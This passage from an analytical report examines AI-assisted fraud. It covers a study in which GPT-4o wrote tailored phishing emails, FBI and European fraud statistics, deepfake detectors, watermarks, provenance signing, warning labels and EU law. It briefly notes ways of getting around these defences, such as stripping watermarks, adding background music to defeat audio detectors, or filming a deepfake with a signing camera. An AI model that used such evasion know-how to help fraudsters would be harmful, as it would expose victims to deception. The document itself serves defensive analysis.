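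In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) studied how closely a message fits its target. They asked 180 working adults in the United States for details of their jobs and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write phishing emails to each one. The least personal emails mentioned only the workplace. The next level added the person's name and job title, the next added their responsibilities, and the most personal added a colleague's name and a shared project. Participants rated how convincing each email was and chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it.

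Each added level of detail raised the average rating by 2.4 points out of 100 and the odds of choosing to open the link by 28%. If 20% of people would open the link in the least personal email, about 34% would open it in the most personal one. Participants' explanations show that details helped when they matched the person's role and routine. Wrong or vague details raised suspicion, as did requests through an unusual channel.

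This suggests that a counterfeit can look perfect and still fail because its story doesn't fit the target's situation. An email with the right logo and flawless grammar will not fool an accounts clerk if it asks her to approve something her department never handles. Studies that only test whether people can tell a machine's voice or prose from a person's may therefore miss much of what makes a fraud believable.

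Participants knew that every message was simulated phishing and only said what they would do, which probably made them more careful than they would be when working through a full inbox. The study also can't show how fit interacts with pressure, because Francia and colleagues left the tone and persuasive techniques to GPT-4o, so urgency and authority could appear at any level of detail.

### The missing experiment

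None of these experiments varies the quality of a forged artifact and the amount of pressure independently and then measures compliance. The closest is a study described in *A Survey on the Principles of Persuasion as a Social Engineering Strategy*, which combined three kinds of persuasion (authority, scarcity and social proof) with three kinds of email (genuine, phishing and spear phishing, which is phishing tailored to its target). Participants found phishing and spear phishing hardest to detect when the emails used authority. But this study also measured detection rather than compliance, by testing whether people could sort the emails correctly.

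*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* reports that test emails were markedly more effective when they combined strong cues, such as an appeal to kindness in a personalised message that seemed to come from inside the organisation. The apparent sender is forged and the appeal to kindness is psychological, so the result gives weak support to the layers view. The support is weak because two cues that work independently would also do better together than either would alone.

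*Breaking Bad Email Habits* describes a mock phishing experiment that gave 474 students emails varying in how pleasant, arousing and certain they were. The experiment tests every combination of these factors, which is the right kind of design, but all three concern the reader's emotions. The claim that people under pressure become worse at spotting fakes therefore still has no direct test here. Ashraf bases that claim on a general theory that hurried people think less carefully.

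A better experiment could use employees of a large firm who had agreed, months earlier, to receive occasional fake requests. All would get the same false request, seemingly from their manager, to buy a 50-dollar gift card and send the code. One group would get it as a text from an unknown number, another as a voice message with a crude clone of the manager's voice, and a third as a voice message with an excellent clone. In each group, half would be told that any time this week is fine, and half that they must do it within 20 minutes and keep it confidential.

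The researchers would record which employees sent the code and which called the manager first. Afterwards they would ask employees whether they had believed the message, to see whether pressure had prevented doubt or overridden it. Some employees should get genuine requests with the same wording, because ignoring fake requests is not a useful improvement if employees also ignore real ones.

Interpreting the results would be harder than the earlier example of four groups suggests. In that example, compliance was 5% with neither a convincing fake nor pressure, 15% with either alone, and about 25% with both if the effects add up. But independent effects might multiply the odds instead. The fake raises the odds of compliance from 1 to 19 to 3 to 17, a factor of about 3.4. If pressure multiplies them by the same factor again, 37% should comply. A result of 35% would look like strong support for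 the layers view if the effects were expected to add, but like no support if they were expected to multiply, so the researchers would need to choose their calculation in advance.

The choice also affects how many participants researchers need. If 50% complied with the combined request, about 70 people in each of the four groups would usually be enough to show that this was more than 25%. Showing that it was more than the 37% predicted by multiplying the odds would take about 1,160 in each group, largely because so few people comply when the request has neither a fake nor pressure. Gressel and colleagues had 22 participants altogether.

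A reversal would be easier to interpret. If pressure made people less likely to comply with the text from an unknown number but more likely to comply with the excellent clone, the effects of pressure and forgery quality would not look independent under any method of calculation.

The experiment could also test whether the forgery has to suit the pressure. Some employees would hear a clone of their own manager's voice, and others would hear an equally realistic voice claiming to be the firm's outside lawyer. If the layers view is right, an order to hurry should increase compliance more when it comes from the manager's voice, because employees are used to obeying their manager. If it increases compliance equally for both voices, the forgery may do little more than make the request believable.

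Even a large study of this kind would only test a scenario like a manager asking for a gift card. No ethics committee would let researchers convince a mother that her son was in a police cell, so the strongest form of pressure in these frauds is the hardest to study experimentally.

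## What do fraud records show, and do criminals switch methods when one is blocked?

Official fraud statistics cover real losses on a scale that no experiment can match. But agencies classify frauds differently, and the classification largely determines whether a case looks like a problem of fake content, deceived people or weak payment controls. The FBI would file the bail call under confidence and romance fraud, with an extra label if the mother mentioned AI. European regulators would count it as "manipulation of the payer" if she paid by bank transfer. Neither would record the deadline, and only the FBI might record the cloned voice.

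### Complaints that mention AI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Of these, 22,364 complaints (2.2%) carried a new label, "AI Related", and they accounted for $893 million (4.3%) of the losses. Investment fraud made up $632 million, or 71%, of the AI-related losses.

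A complaint gets the label if it mentions AI. Like the Hong Kong count of deepfake scams, this can miss cases where the victim doesn't know that the fraudster used AI. A company often can't tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote a fraudulent email. Only 135 of 24,768 complaints about business email compromise, in which criminals hijack or imitate a business contact to redirect payments, mention AI. The number of these cases that involved AI may be far higher, but nobody can work it out from the complaints.

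The label can also overstate AI's role. A victim may mention AI because a fake fund claimed to trade with it, or because she later suspects that a chatbot wrote the messages. Even when a fraudster did use AI, it may only have corrected the grammar in messages that would have deceived the victim anyway.

The FBI reports that investment scams linked to AI caused $632 million in losses, while all investment scams caused more than $8 billion. It concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved, but this doesn't follow, because the same gap would appear if most investment scams used no AI.

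The average loss in complaints that mention AI is about $39,900, nearly double the $20,700 average for all complaints. Much of the difference arises because investment fraud complaints mention AI more often, and investment fraud losses are large with or without AI. Within single types of fraud, losses are not consistently higher or lower when a complaint mentions AI.

| Type of fraud | Share of complaints that mention AI | Average loss, complaints that mention AI | Average loss, all complaints |
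|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 6.0% | $145,100 | $118,500 |
| Business email compromise | 0.5% | $224,100 | $123,000 |
| Confidence and romance | 2.7% | $30,400 | $40,100 |
| Tech and customer support | 1.2% | $33,900 | $44,700 |
| Government impersonation | 0.8% | $27,200 | $24,600 |

In romance and tech support fraud, victims who mentioned AI lost less than average. The high figure for business email compromise comes from only 135 complaints, so a few very large losses could explain it.

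The breakdown by type also leaves out about 40% of the AI complaints and 11% of the money, since the types listed add up to only 13,496 complaints and $799 million. The FBI's main table of crime types has a similar gap, so the missing complaints may lack a type.

Even with better reporting, the label would not measure forged content alone, because it also covers AI-generated conversation. In investment scams, the FBI describes AI generating thousands of varied conversations, which help a fraudster win trust, as well as fake videos and voices of celebrities and chief executives. Both count towards the same $632 million. The statistics have no equivalent label for pressure, and their only other labels are for cryptocurrency and crimes against children. The FBI's press release, which appears in HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*, does mention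 scammers' "pressure techniques" in the same sentence as their fakes.

Counterfeit messages look like the main problem when fraud is ranked by complaints, but long deceptions about money dominate when it is ranked by losses. Phishing and spoofing, which the FBI defines by messages and calls that purport to come from a legitimate company, made up 19% of complaints but only 1% of losses. Investment fraud made up 7% of complaints and 41% of losses. Sextortion nearly disappears from the ranking by losses, which are a poor measure of what that crime does to people. The FBI received more than 75,000 submissions about it, but victims who gave their age reported losing only about $44 million.

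### Counting by the victim's part in the payment

Banks sort fraud by whether the customer made the payment, partly because that affects who bears the loss. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, separates authorised fraud, such as the bail call, from unauthorised fraud, such as the use of stolen card details. In 2025, authorised fraud caused losses of £576.4 million in 248,070 cases, and unauthorised fraud caused losses of £703.4 million in 3.8 million cases. Authorised fraud made up 6% of cases but 45% of losses, up from 35% of losses in 2020.

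Some "unauthorised" fraud depends on deceiving the customer, so the "authorised" and "unauthorised" categories don't separate fraud against people from fraud against computer systems. Criminals who have stolen someone's card details often still need a one-time passcode, a short code that the bank sends to the customer's phone. They talk the customer into revealing it, then buy something online or add the card to a digital wallet on their own phone. The fraud counts as unauthorised because the customer did not make the purchase.

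UK Finance describes this as a prevalent way of compromising cards but does not give its share of losses. Purchases with stolen card details cost £423.5 million in 2025. If a quarter of that sum involved a customer who gave up a passcode, fraud that relied on deceiving customers would become the larger category, at about £682 million compared with about £598 million for the rest.

Some cases are hard to classify even with all the facts. Open Banking (2026), a monitoring report on British payments made through apps that connect to people's bank accounts, describes newer scams as increasingly hard to classify because it is unclear when the victim loses control of the account.

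Whether the victim authorised a payment also doesn't show what deceived him. A man who pays for a car that doesn't exist and an employee who obeys a fabricated finance chief have both made authorised payments. UK Finance divides authorised fraud into eight types. It defines one of them, CEO fraud, as a scammer impersonating a senior person to get an urgent payment. Because this definition already includes both a false identity and pressure, as Ashraf's definition of a synthetic trust attack does, counting such cases can't show how often the two occur together.

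A British version of the Arup case would count as CEO fraud. Losses in this category were £5.6 million in 2025, less than half the previous year's total, across only 197 cases. This is evidence against the idea that cloned executives are already driving up fraud in Britain. But a single loss as big as Arup's would have been several times the annual total, so the figure is a poor guide to the danger of rare, very large frauds.

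The European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) sorts fraud by whether the criminal issued the payment order, altered someone else's order, or manipulated the payer into making the payment. The "manipulation of the payer" category covers all kinds of impersonation and phishing, so it doesn't measure psychological exploitation alone. An accounts clerk who checked a forged letter by every sensible means and then paid would count as a manipulated payer, even though the fraudsters exploited no weakness in her reasoning.

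### Stronger authentication and deceived customers

Displacement means that criminals who can no longer use one method turn to another. Payment fraud offers a useful test because the European Union made banks strengthen their checks. Strong customer authentication requires customers to prove their identity in at least two ways, such as with a password and a phone, so a stolen password alone is not enough.

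For online payments, the proof also has to apply to a particular amount and payee, so a thief who intercepts the code for a 40-euro purchase can't use it to send himself 4,000 euros. But if a caller has persuaded the customer that her savings are in danger, she will approve the fraudulent transfer herself, and the bank will receive a valid code. Criminals who can no longer make payments without the customer therefore have an obvious reason to trick her into making them.

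At first glance, fraud records suggest that criminals switch methods when one is blocked. Remote card fraud declined significantly as strong authentication was introduced in 2021, according to the EBA. From 2022 onwards, manipulation of the payer made up a growing share of fraud in credit transfers, payments sent directly from one bank account to another.

| Half-year | Share of fraud by value | Share of fraud by number of payments |
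|---|---|---|
| First half of 2022 | 57% | 43% |
| Second half of 2022 | 62% | 47% |
| First half of 2023 | 63% | 48% |
| Second half of 2023 | 67% | 61% |
| First half of 2024 | 71% | 69% |
| Second half of 2024 | 76% | 72% |

Manipulation's share of fraud losses can rise even when criminals are not deceiving more customers. If manipulation accounts for 60 million of 100 million euros in losses and banks then block 20 million euros of other fraud, its share rises from 60% to 75%.

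The amounts rose too, so that isn't the whole explanation here. Fraudulent credit transfers reached €2.5 billion in 2024, up 24% in a year. At annual shares of 65% and 74%, manipulation of payers grew from roughly €1.3 billion to €1.9 billion, while all other credit-transfer fraud stayed at around €0.7 billion. Almost all of the increase therefore came from deceiving payers.

It is much less clear whether authentication caused that growth. The series starts in 2022, after most of the new checks had been introduced, so it doesn't allow a comparison with the period before them. Banks also applied strong authentication to a nearly constant 77% or 78% of credit transfers by value in every half-year from 2022 to 2024, so it is unlikely to have directly caused a 19-point rise in the share of manipulated payers. It could still have had a delayed effect if criminals took several years to build the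 call centres, scripts and fake websites that large-scale deception requires.

Card fraud rose by 4% in 2024, to €1.3 billion. We might expect it to have kept falling if criminals had simply moved from cards to credit transfers.

Several other changes could have increased manipulation even if criminals hadn't switched methods. The EBA and ECB point to social networks, where fraudsters can find victims, learn about them and win their trust. Instant transfers also became more common, and they give banks less time to stop a payment. In the EU countries with full data, the number of instant transfers rose by 98% over three years, while the number of fraudulent ones rose by 175%. Cheaper AI-generated conversation may have contributed, but these figures don't measure its effect.

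Some of the change may also come from how banks report fraud. *A deep dive into payment fraud in the EU*, a Payments Industry Intelligence article on the previous edition, puts manipulation at 57% of credit-transfer fraud in the first half of 2023. The newer edition gives 63% for the same six months. The totals have changed as well. In its announcement of the first edition, the EBA (2024) put all payment fraud in 2022 at €4.3 billion. Comparing that with the newer edition's €4.2 billion for 2024 suggests a slight fall, but within the newer edition fraud rose by 17% in 2024 alone. The two regulators warn against comparing editions for this reason. A six-point revision is too small to explain the whole rise from 57% to 76%, but large enough to cast doubt on the size of any half-year's change.

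Credit transfers with strong authentication had higher fraud rates than those without it. The EBA and ECB think this is largely because banks can skip strong authentication for safer payments, such as transfers between a customer's own accounts. The difference is therefore weak evidence that criminals now concentrate on getting customers to authenticate.

### Criminals who keep the old method

Criminals can also respond to a new check by looking for payments that don't require it. FStech's *Payment fraud rate in EEA remained stable in 2024* reports that regulators' concerns include fraudsters targeting exempt transactions and manipulating customers into authenticating fraudulent ones.

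Card payment data give some support to the first. In 2024, payments within the European Economic Area, where the rules apply, had twice the fraud rate without strong authentication as with it. Fraud rates were also about 17 times higher when the seller's payment provider was outside the area than for domestic payments. Not all of that gap comes from authentication, because people make most domestic card payments in person, where fraud is much rarer, while many purchases from abroad are online.

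In the British passcode frauds, criminals still use stolen card details, but they add a phone call or message to get past the extra check. UK Finance reports that passcodes have reduced the average loss even though criminals get around them. The average loss on a purchase with stolen card details fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025, but the number of cases more than doubled, to 3.2 million. Total losses therefore fell only slightly, from £432.3 million to £423.5 million. Some of the increase in cases may reflect the growth of online shopping.

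In a foreword to the report, BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, two companies that sell fraud detection, go further and say that criminals now exploit human behaviour instead of technical flaws. They cite a 62% rise in scam attempts at nine British financial institutions, along with a decline in malware and remote-access fraud. But they also report a 112% rise in fraud with stolen devices, which is hard to reconcile with a move away from physical and technical methods.

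### The changing mix of British scams

UK Finance's figures for authorised fraud allow another test. In its terms, a "malicious redirection" scam sends money to a criminal when the victim meant to pay somebody legitimate, for example because a fake email gave new bank details for a solicitor. In a "malicious payee" scam, the money goes to the person the victim meant to pay, but the goods, investment or relationship turn out not to exist. Redirection generally needs an impostor, while a malicious payee may only need to lie about what he is selling. Adding up the losses for the eight scam types gives these totals:

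| Year | Malicious redirection | Malicious payee |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | £220 million | £200 million |
| 2021 | £284 million | £299 million |
| 2022 | £241 million | £245 million |
| 2023 | £198 million | £262 million |
| 2024 | £160 million | £324 million |
| 2025 | £139 million | £437 million |

Between 2021 and 2025, redirection losses fell by £145 million and malicious-payee losses rose by £138 million. The timing doesn't fit a switch from one method to the other, even though the amounts are similar. Most of the fall in redirection losses came before the end of 2023, when malicious-payee losses were also lower than in 2021. In 2025, malicious-payee losses rose by £113 million while redirection losses fell by only £21 million. Even if criminals had moved all of that £21 million to the other method, it would explain less than a fifth of the rise.

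The timing is also inconclusive, because UK Finance records a loss only once the fraud is confirmed. People may take years to realise that an investment or partner was fake, so some of the money counted in 2025 left victims' accounts much earlier.

UK Finance's explanation doesn't require any criminal to change methods. Banks can check whether the name on an account matches the name the customer typed, and can show a warning before payment. Both help when an impostor has supplied false account details. They help much less when the customer believes in the payee, because the name will match and she may ignore the warning. If banks stop one kind of fraud while a separate group of criminals expands the other, the totals will look the same as if criminals had switched methods.

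Separate groups could quite plausibly be responsible. The FBI attributes cryptocurrency investment scams largely to organised criminal businesses in Southeast Asia, and those scams cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025. UK Finance notes that investment scams worry banks and police in countries including Canada and Malaysia. A global cause is more likely to explain a worldwide rise than warning messages on British banking apps are. To show displacement, researchers would need to follow the same criminal groups before and after a new control, or compare similar countries that introduced it at different times, and none of these statistics comes from such a study.

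### If somebody could block cloned voices

The records give reason to expect some switching if companies became good at blocking synthetic media. A fraudster who can't clone a son's voice can send a text pretending to be him on a new phone, just as a thief who can't use stolen card details alone can ask for a passcode. But the block would still be useful. Suppose cloned-voice calls cost families £100 million a year, and the same fraudsters could take only £35 million using plain lies. Families would be £65 million a year better off.

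The amount fraudsters could still take would also help show how much the forgery had contributed. Nobody can do this calculation with the present figures, because the British and European ones don't separate deceived payers who encountered forged content from those who were only lied to, and the FBI's AI label depends on what victims noticed.

Payment authentication is an imperfect guide to what would happen, because a payment has to pass through a bank, which can insist on a check. A fraudster can reach a mother by phone, text or a dozen messaging apps, and can choose one that does not screen for cloned voices. The higher card-fraud rates on payments without strong authentication suggest that such gaps matter. But if a deception takes longer or convinces fewer people, the fraudster has to work harder for each success, and some attempts may no longer be worth making.

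A criminal can't switch to a plain lie when the forgery has to fool a bank's face-matching software. Better detection should therefore be harder to get around in identity-check fraud than in fraud against people. Even there, a criminal who needs an account can pay somebody to open one with a real face and a real passport. Banks call such people money mules, and 12,438 of them were disrupted in 2025, according to data from UK Finance's intelligence unit.

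## What can defences aimed at fake content achieve?

How much blocking cloned voices would save depends on how well anyone can recognise or prevent them. The four main tools are detectors, which look for signs of forgery in a file; watermarks, which mark AI output as a system creates it; signed provenance records, which document where a file came from; and visible labels, which tell people that content is fake or AI-made. None of these tools can establish whether a message is honest.

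### Detectors

Developers build a detector by training a model on real and fake files to find patterns that separate them, such as lips that don't move in time with the words. The model gives each new file a score, and whoever runs it sets the threshold above which a file counts as fake. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more real files. The score reflects how closely a file resembles the fakes in the training data, so a fake made with a newer tool may score low.

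Researchers often summarise a detector's performance as its AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that it scores a random fake higher than a random real file. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

Bengio and colleagues report that detectors perform about 50% worse on real-world deepfakes than on the usual benchmarks. The figure comes from Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025). Their paper, *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, tested leading open-source detectors on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as suspicious during 2024. AUC was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on older test sets. The scores listed for three video detectors fell from an average of 0.93 to 0.55, a drop of about 41% rather than 50%. Both percentages understate how poorly the detectors performed, since an AUC of 0.55 is barely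 better than guessing.

Commercial detectors did better. The best ones classified 78% of videos, 82% of images and 89% of audio correctly. None reached 90%, the minimum Chandra and colleagues expect of a trained analyst. They based that figure on how often their own labellers agreed with each other, but labellers can agree and still be wrong. The audio result is probably too high, because they sometimes used commercial detectors to help decide which clips were fake. But people often submitted files because they couldn't tell whether the files were real, so detectors might do better on an ordinary batch.

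Those tests used commercial products available in December 2024, but later work has not reported that the problem is solved. Pirogov and Artemev (2025), in *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, built a set of more than 500,000 deepfake images and found that fewer than half of the detectors they tested had an AUC above 0.6. Simple changes, such as the JPEG compression that many apps apply to every picture, could make the results significantly worse. Two papers from July 2026, *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* and *VendorBench-100*, still describe a wide gap between laboratory and real-world performance, but both cite Chandra and colleagues' results, so they are not fully independent evidence.

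Newer training data helps detectors. After Chandra and colleagues retrained the open-source models on part of their collection, the best one classified 86% of audio clips correctly, close to the best commercial product. But forgers can change tools. They can also add background music, which cut the accuracy of the retrained audio models by about 18%.

An imperfect detector can be more useful than a human listener. The best commercial audio detector caught 84% of the fakes, and its other scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 7% of real clips. If a bank ran it on the 1,000 calls in the earlier example, ten of which used cloned voices, it would catch about eight clones and flag about 74 real customers. The clerk who relied on her ears suspected six clones and 323 real customers. About nine in ten callers flagged by the detector would still be genuine, so the bank should ask them another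 question rather than accuse them of fraud. Poor phone audio would probably make the detector less accurate.

### Watermarks and signed records

A watermark is a pattern that software can look for, so detection doesn't have to rely on guesswork. An AI system adds the pattern as it generates a picture or a sound, by making small changes that people don't notice. If the software finds the pattern, the content very probably came from a system that uses that watermark.

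A file without a watermark may still be AI-generated. Bengio and colleagues warn that skilled people can remove watermarks or deceive the software that reads them, especially with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A forger might also add a watermark to a real recording to make it look artificial. AI companies could instead keep a log of everything their systems produce and compare suspicious files with it. This would work without a watermark, but the log would be enormous, a forger could alter the file to avoid a match, and the company would be storing a record of what its customers had made.

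Signed provenance records can also authenticate real content. A camera can compute a short digital fingerprint of a recording and sign it with a secret key stored in the device. An editing program can add a description of each change and sign the new version. The recipient's software then checks the signature with a matching public key and recomputes the fingerprint. If somebody has altered even one frame since the last signature, the new fingerprint will differ from the signed one.

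A valid provenance record shows that the holder of a particular key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show that the message is honest, since a fraudster can sign a video of himself lying. He can also point a camera that signs its footage at a screen playing a deepfake, and the record will correctly show that the camera filmed the footage.

A missing provenance record is stronger evidence that a video is fake when more genuine videos carry one. Suppose half the videos a newsroom receives are fake, and no fake carries a valid record. If 5% of genuine videos carry one, a missing record raises the chance that a video is fake from 50% to only about 51%, compared with about 95% if 95% of genuine videos do. Most recordings people exchange today have no such record, so its absence is very weak evidence that a recording is fake.

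A single firm could reach 95% long before the public does. If a finance chief signs every payment order, an unsigned order is a strong warning, and an employee can notice it without judging a face or voice. But fraudsters would probably offer an excuse for the missing signature, as the Ferrari caller did when he claimed the deal was too confidential for his usual phone. The signature would then protect the firm only if employees refused unsigned orders whatever the caller told them.

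### Telling people that a video is fake

Once someone knows a video is fake, they can label it. According to Bengio and colleagues, warning labels in one study raised people's accuracy at identifying AI-generated videos from 10.7% to 21.6%. They cite a 2022 version of the study. In the published article, *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (Lewis, Vu and colleagues, 2023), the 21.6% measures something narrower than the word "label" suggests.

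Lewis and colleagues showed British participants five short clips of the actor Tom Cruise, one of them a deepfake. They told one group that at least one clip was fake, without saying which. In that group, 21.6% selected only the deepfake, while 45% selected more than one clip. Among those who selected just one, 39% chose correctly, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Unwarned participants were instead asked whether anything seemed out of the ordinary, and about a third said yes, whether or not they had seen the deepfake. The study therefore shows that a general warning doesn't make people good at spotting deepfakes, but it did not test the effect of a label that identifies the fake.

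Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, did test that. For their first two experiments, they made a deepfake video in which a fictional local official, apparently filmed in secret, admits to taking a bribe. Some participants first read that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake", some read only that deepfakes exist, and others read no warning. The second experiment, with 275 participants, also included a real version of the video, in which an actor played the official. The table gives the share of participants who thought the official was guilty and cited the video as a reason.

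| | No warning | Warning that deepfakes exist | Warning that this video is a deepfake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Real video | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |

The figure was 10.4% in a comparison group that saw a version with noise over the incriminating words, so the specific warning removed about half of the deepfake's effect. The groups were small, with 34 to 48 people in each, but a third experiment gave a similar result with a different video, in which a vegan influencer seemed to confess to eating meat. The warning reduced belief in her guilt from 87.5% to 56%.

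Some participants may not have trusted the warning. But in the first experiment, 28 of the 52 participants who saw the specific warning and said they believed the video was a deepfake still relied on it to conclude that the official was guilty. In the third experiment, 15 of 30 did the same.

This looks irrational, since a fake confession is no evidence of guilt and participants could answer "impossible to say". But Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge they can't rule out that some participants, judging a fictional man from a fictional fake, said what the story implied, as cinema-goers would.

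*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in two larger experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain. Participants read about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake in which a supposed witness named a local politician as the driver. A warning made people less convinced of the politician's guilt, but they were still more convinced of it than participants who had not seen the video. In the second experiment, some participants also heard that the witness had convictions for fraud. The warning and this information together removed only about half of the video's effect.

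Part of the suspicion that remained after the warning may have been reasonable. The warning said only that the video's content was "likely to be false", and the comparison group had never heard anyone accuse the politician. Someone who hears an accusation that is probably fake has slightly more reason for suspicion than someone who has heard nothing. Spearing and colleagues also suggest that people dislike leaving an event unexplained, so they keep blaming the only culprit they have.

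These results count against the idea that a forgery influences people only while they believe it is genuine. They also give some support to the layers view's claim that defenders should look beyond the fake itself. But the experiments provide little evidence on whether a warning would stop a payment. Participants lost nothing by misjudging a fictional official, whereas a mother who accepts that she is hearing a clone of her son's voice has hardly any reason left to send 6,000 dollars. Participants also faced no deadline or threat, so the experiments can't show whether fear might make people ignore a warning they would follow when calm.

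The results are more worrying for the person in the video. If some viewers still think worse of an official after learning that his confession was fake, a label won't fully restore his reputation, and removing the video would protect him better.

Wrong labels also do harm. As the table shows, calling a real confession a deepfake reduced the share of people who relied on it from 89.7% to 65.8%. A guilty official can therefore benefit from claiming that a genuine recording is fake, which researchers call the liar's dividend. The general warning also made people less likely to believe the real video, although it didn't convince more of them that the deepfake was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding general warnings for this reason.

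### Telling people that AI wrote a message

An "AI-generated" label makes a weaker claim than a "deepfake" label, because it identifies the author without indicating that anything is false. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some saw a label attributing the message to an expert AI model, others saw one attributing it to a human policy expert, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved people's views by an average of 9.74 percentage points. Although 92% of those who saw a label believed it, the labels did not significantly change how persuasive the messages were.

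That isn't necessarily a failure of reasoning, because a good argument for paying athletes is just as good if a machine wrote it. PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* notes that the texts were deliberately factual and logical, and that the data come from 2024. A label might have more effect on a weak or dishonest message, or as people's opinions of AI change.

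Labelling content as AI-generated might also do harm. The Debrief reports an experiment in which more than 400 people read science posts from social media. The label sometimes made misinformation seem more credible and correct information less so. Perhaps readers associated AI with confident technical language, which seemed more natural to them in some posts than in others. Whatever the reason, people can't use a label about authorship to sort true claims from false ones.

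To help against fraud, a label has to contradict something the victim believes. "An AI system generated this voice" would contradict a mother's belief that she is talking to her son. A similar label on a sales pitch for a fake fund would not contradict the victim's belief that the fund is real, since honest firms also use AI to write advertisements.

### What content-based law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has made several of these tools legally mandatory since 2 August 2026. According to *AI Act update*, from Luxembourg's industry federation FEDIL, people must be told when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. AI-generated text, images, video and audio must carry marks that software can read. Deployers, meaning those who use a system to make deepfakes, must disclose that the content is artificial.

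The EU had planned for its rules on high-risk AI systems to take effect on the same day. An amending law known as the Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed most of those rules to 2 December 2027, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me* notes that the Omnibus left Article 50 largely unchanged, but it gave some developers more time. Systems already on the market before 2 August have until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, while newer ones must mark it from the start, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* adds that the European Commission has published guidelines and that there is a voluntary code of practice on marking.

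A fraudster won't obey a duty to disclose his own deepfake, but the marking duty could still affect him because it falls on the company that supplies the system. If he clones a voice with a commercial service, the service has to mark the file whatever he intends. He can avoid this by using a modified open-weight model or by removing the mark, but that takes some skill. For the mark to help the mother, it would have to survive the compression of a phone call, and her phone would have to be able to detect it.

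The Omnibus also bans AI systems designed to generate non-consensual intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material. According to FEDIL, the grace period ends on 2 December 2026, so in early October developers still have almost two months to comply. How much the ban covers will depend largely on what regulators count as "designed to", since people can also misuse a general image generator to make such pictures. Unlike a label, the ban can help a girl whose classmates all know that her picture is fake.

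American legislators have also tried to require labels. The AI Labeling Act and the AI Disclosure Act, both introduced in Congress in 2023, would have created rules similar to the EU's, but Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* reports that neither passed. Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, so supporters would have to introduce them again.

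All of these rules concern how content was made or what it shows. The AI Act deals with manipulative techniques in a separate ban.

### Where content defences are strongest

The best argument for defences against fake content is that they can work without the victim's help. A mother who hears a cloned voice on the phone has to recognise it while frightened and alone, but a company that sells voice cloning has time to ask for proof that the speaker agreed. If the company refuses the fraudster's request, the mother may never get the call.

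Developers can also make some fakes harder to produce. Bengio and colleagues describe limiting access to vetted users and removing sexual content from image models' training data. Removing that content makes it harder to generate intimate images of people without their consent. These measures help people whose likeness somebody wants to copy, whereas advice about staying calm or checking a caller's identity would not help them.

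Social media companies can screen public content before most people see it. The best commercial video detector in Chandra and colleagues' tests caught 77% of the fakes. A fraudster might upload an advertisement in which a deepfaked celebrity recommends an investment. If each new version had an independent 23% chance of getting through, he would need between four and five attempts on average. That wouldn't stop a determined fraudster, but if the company closed his account after each failure, he would lose several accounts for every success. In practice, he would probably need fewer attempts, because he would reuse whatever changes had fooled the detector before.

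Defences aimed at fake content suit identity checks even better, because the fraudster only has to fool software. The bank can also tolerate false alarms, because it can ask a wrongly suspected applicant to visit a branch. A signed video stream from the phone's own camera would make it harder to substitute a prepared video, but the fraudster could still hold an altered picture in front of the lens.

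Content tools can also help after a fraud, when investigators can examine a file without being rushed. A forensic expert may be able to show that an executive never gave the order attributed to him. If his firm digitally signs recordings of all its internal meetings, the executive can also point out that the recording in which he seems to demand the money is unsigned.

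## What can defences aimed at psychological influence achieve?

A perfect forgery detector would not flag the messages from "Anna", the invented engineer, because nobody forged them. Defences aimed at psychological influence try to change how people respond to a request, so in principle they should help against plain lies as well as cloned voices. But most of them rely on the judgement of someone whom a fraudster is frightening or charming at the time.

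### Training employees with imitation phishing

Many employers send their staff imitation phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks the link. The theory is that people learn best just after making a mistake. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested this on more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American medical centre, over eight months. They randomly assigned employees to one of four kinds of lesson or to a control group, whose members saw only an error page if they clicked.

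Across ten phishing emails, trained employees clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The choice of email affected click rates far more than training did. In the control group, 1.6% clicked on the least effective email, which was about an Outlook password, while 31% clicked on the most effective, which was about vacation policy. Trained employees clicked on the vacation email about as often as the control group.

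More than half of the lesson sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Employees who finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of failing a later test than those who did not, but people who choose to finish a lesson may be more careful anyway. Ho and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the difference, because employees who finished a lesson without interactive questions did no better afterwards.

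They also found no significant link between how recently employees had taken the annual security course and how often they clicked. In earlier studies they review, security quiz scores fell back to their starting level after four or five months, or in one case after a single month. They describe an experiment by Lain and colleagues in which training worked no better than an email warning of consequences for failing future tests. Much of the benefit of training may therefore come from reminding people that phishing exists.

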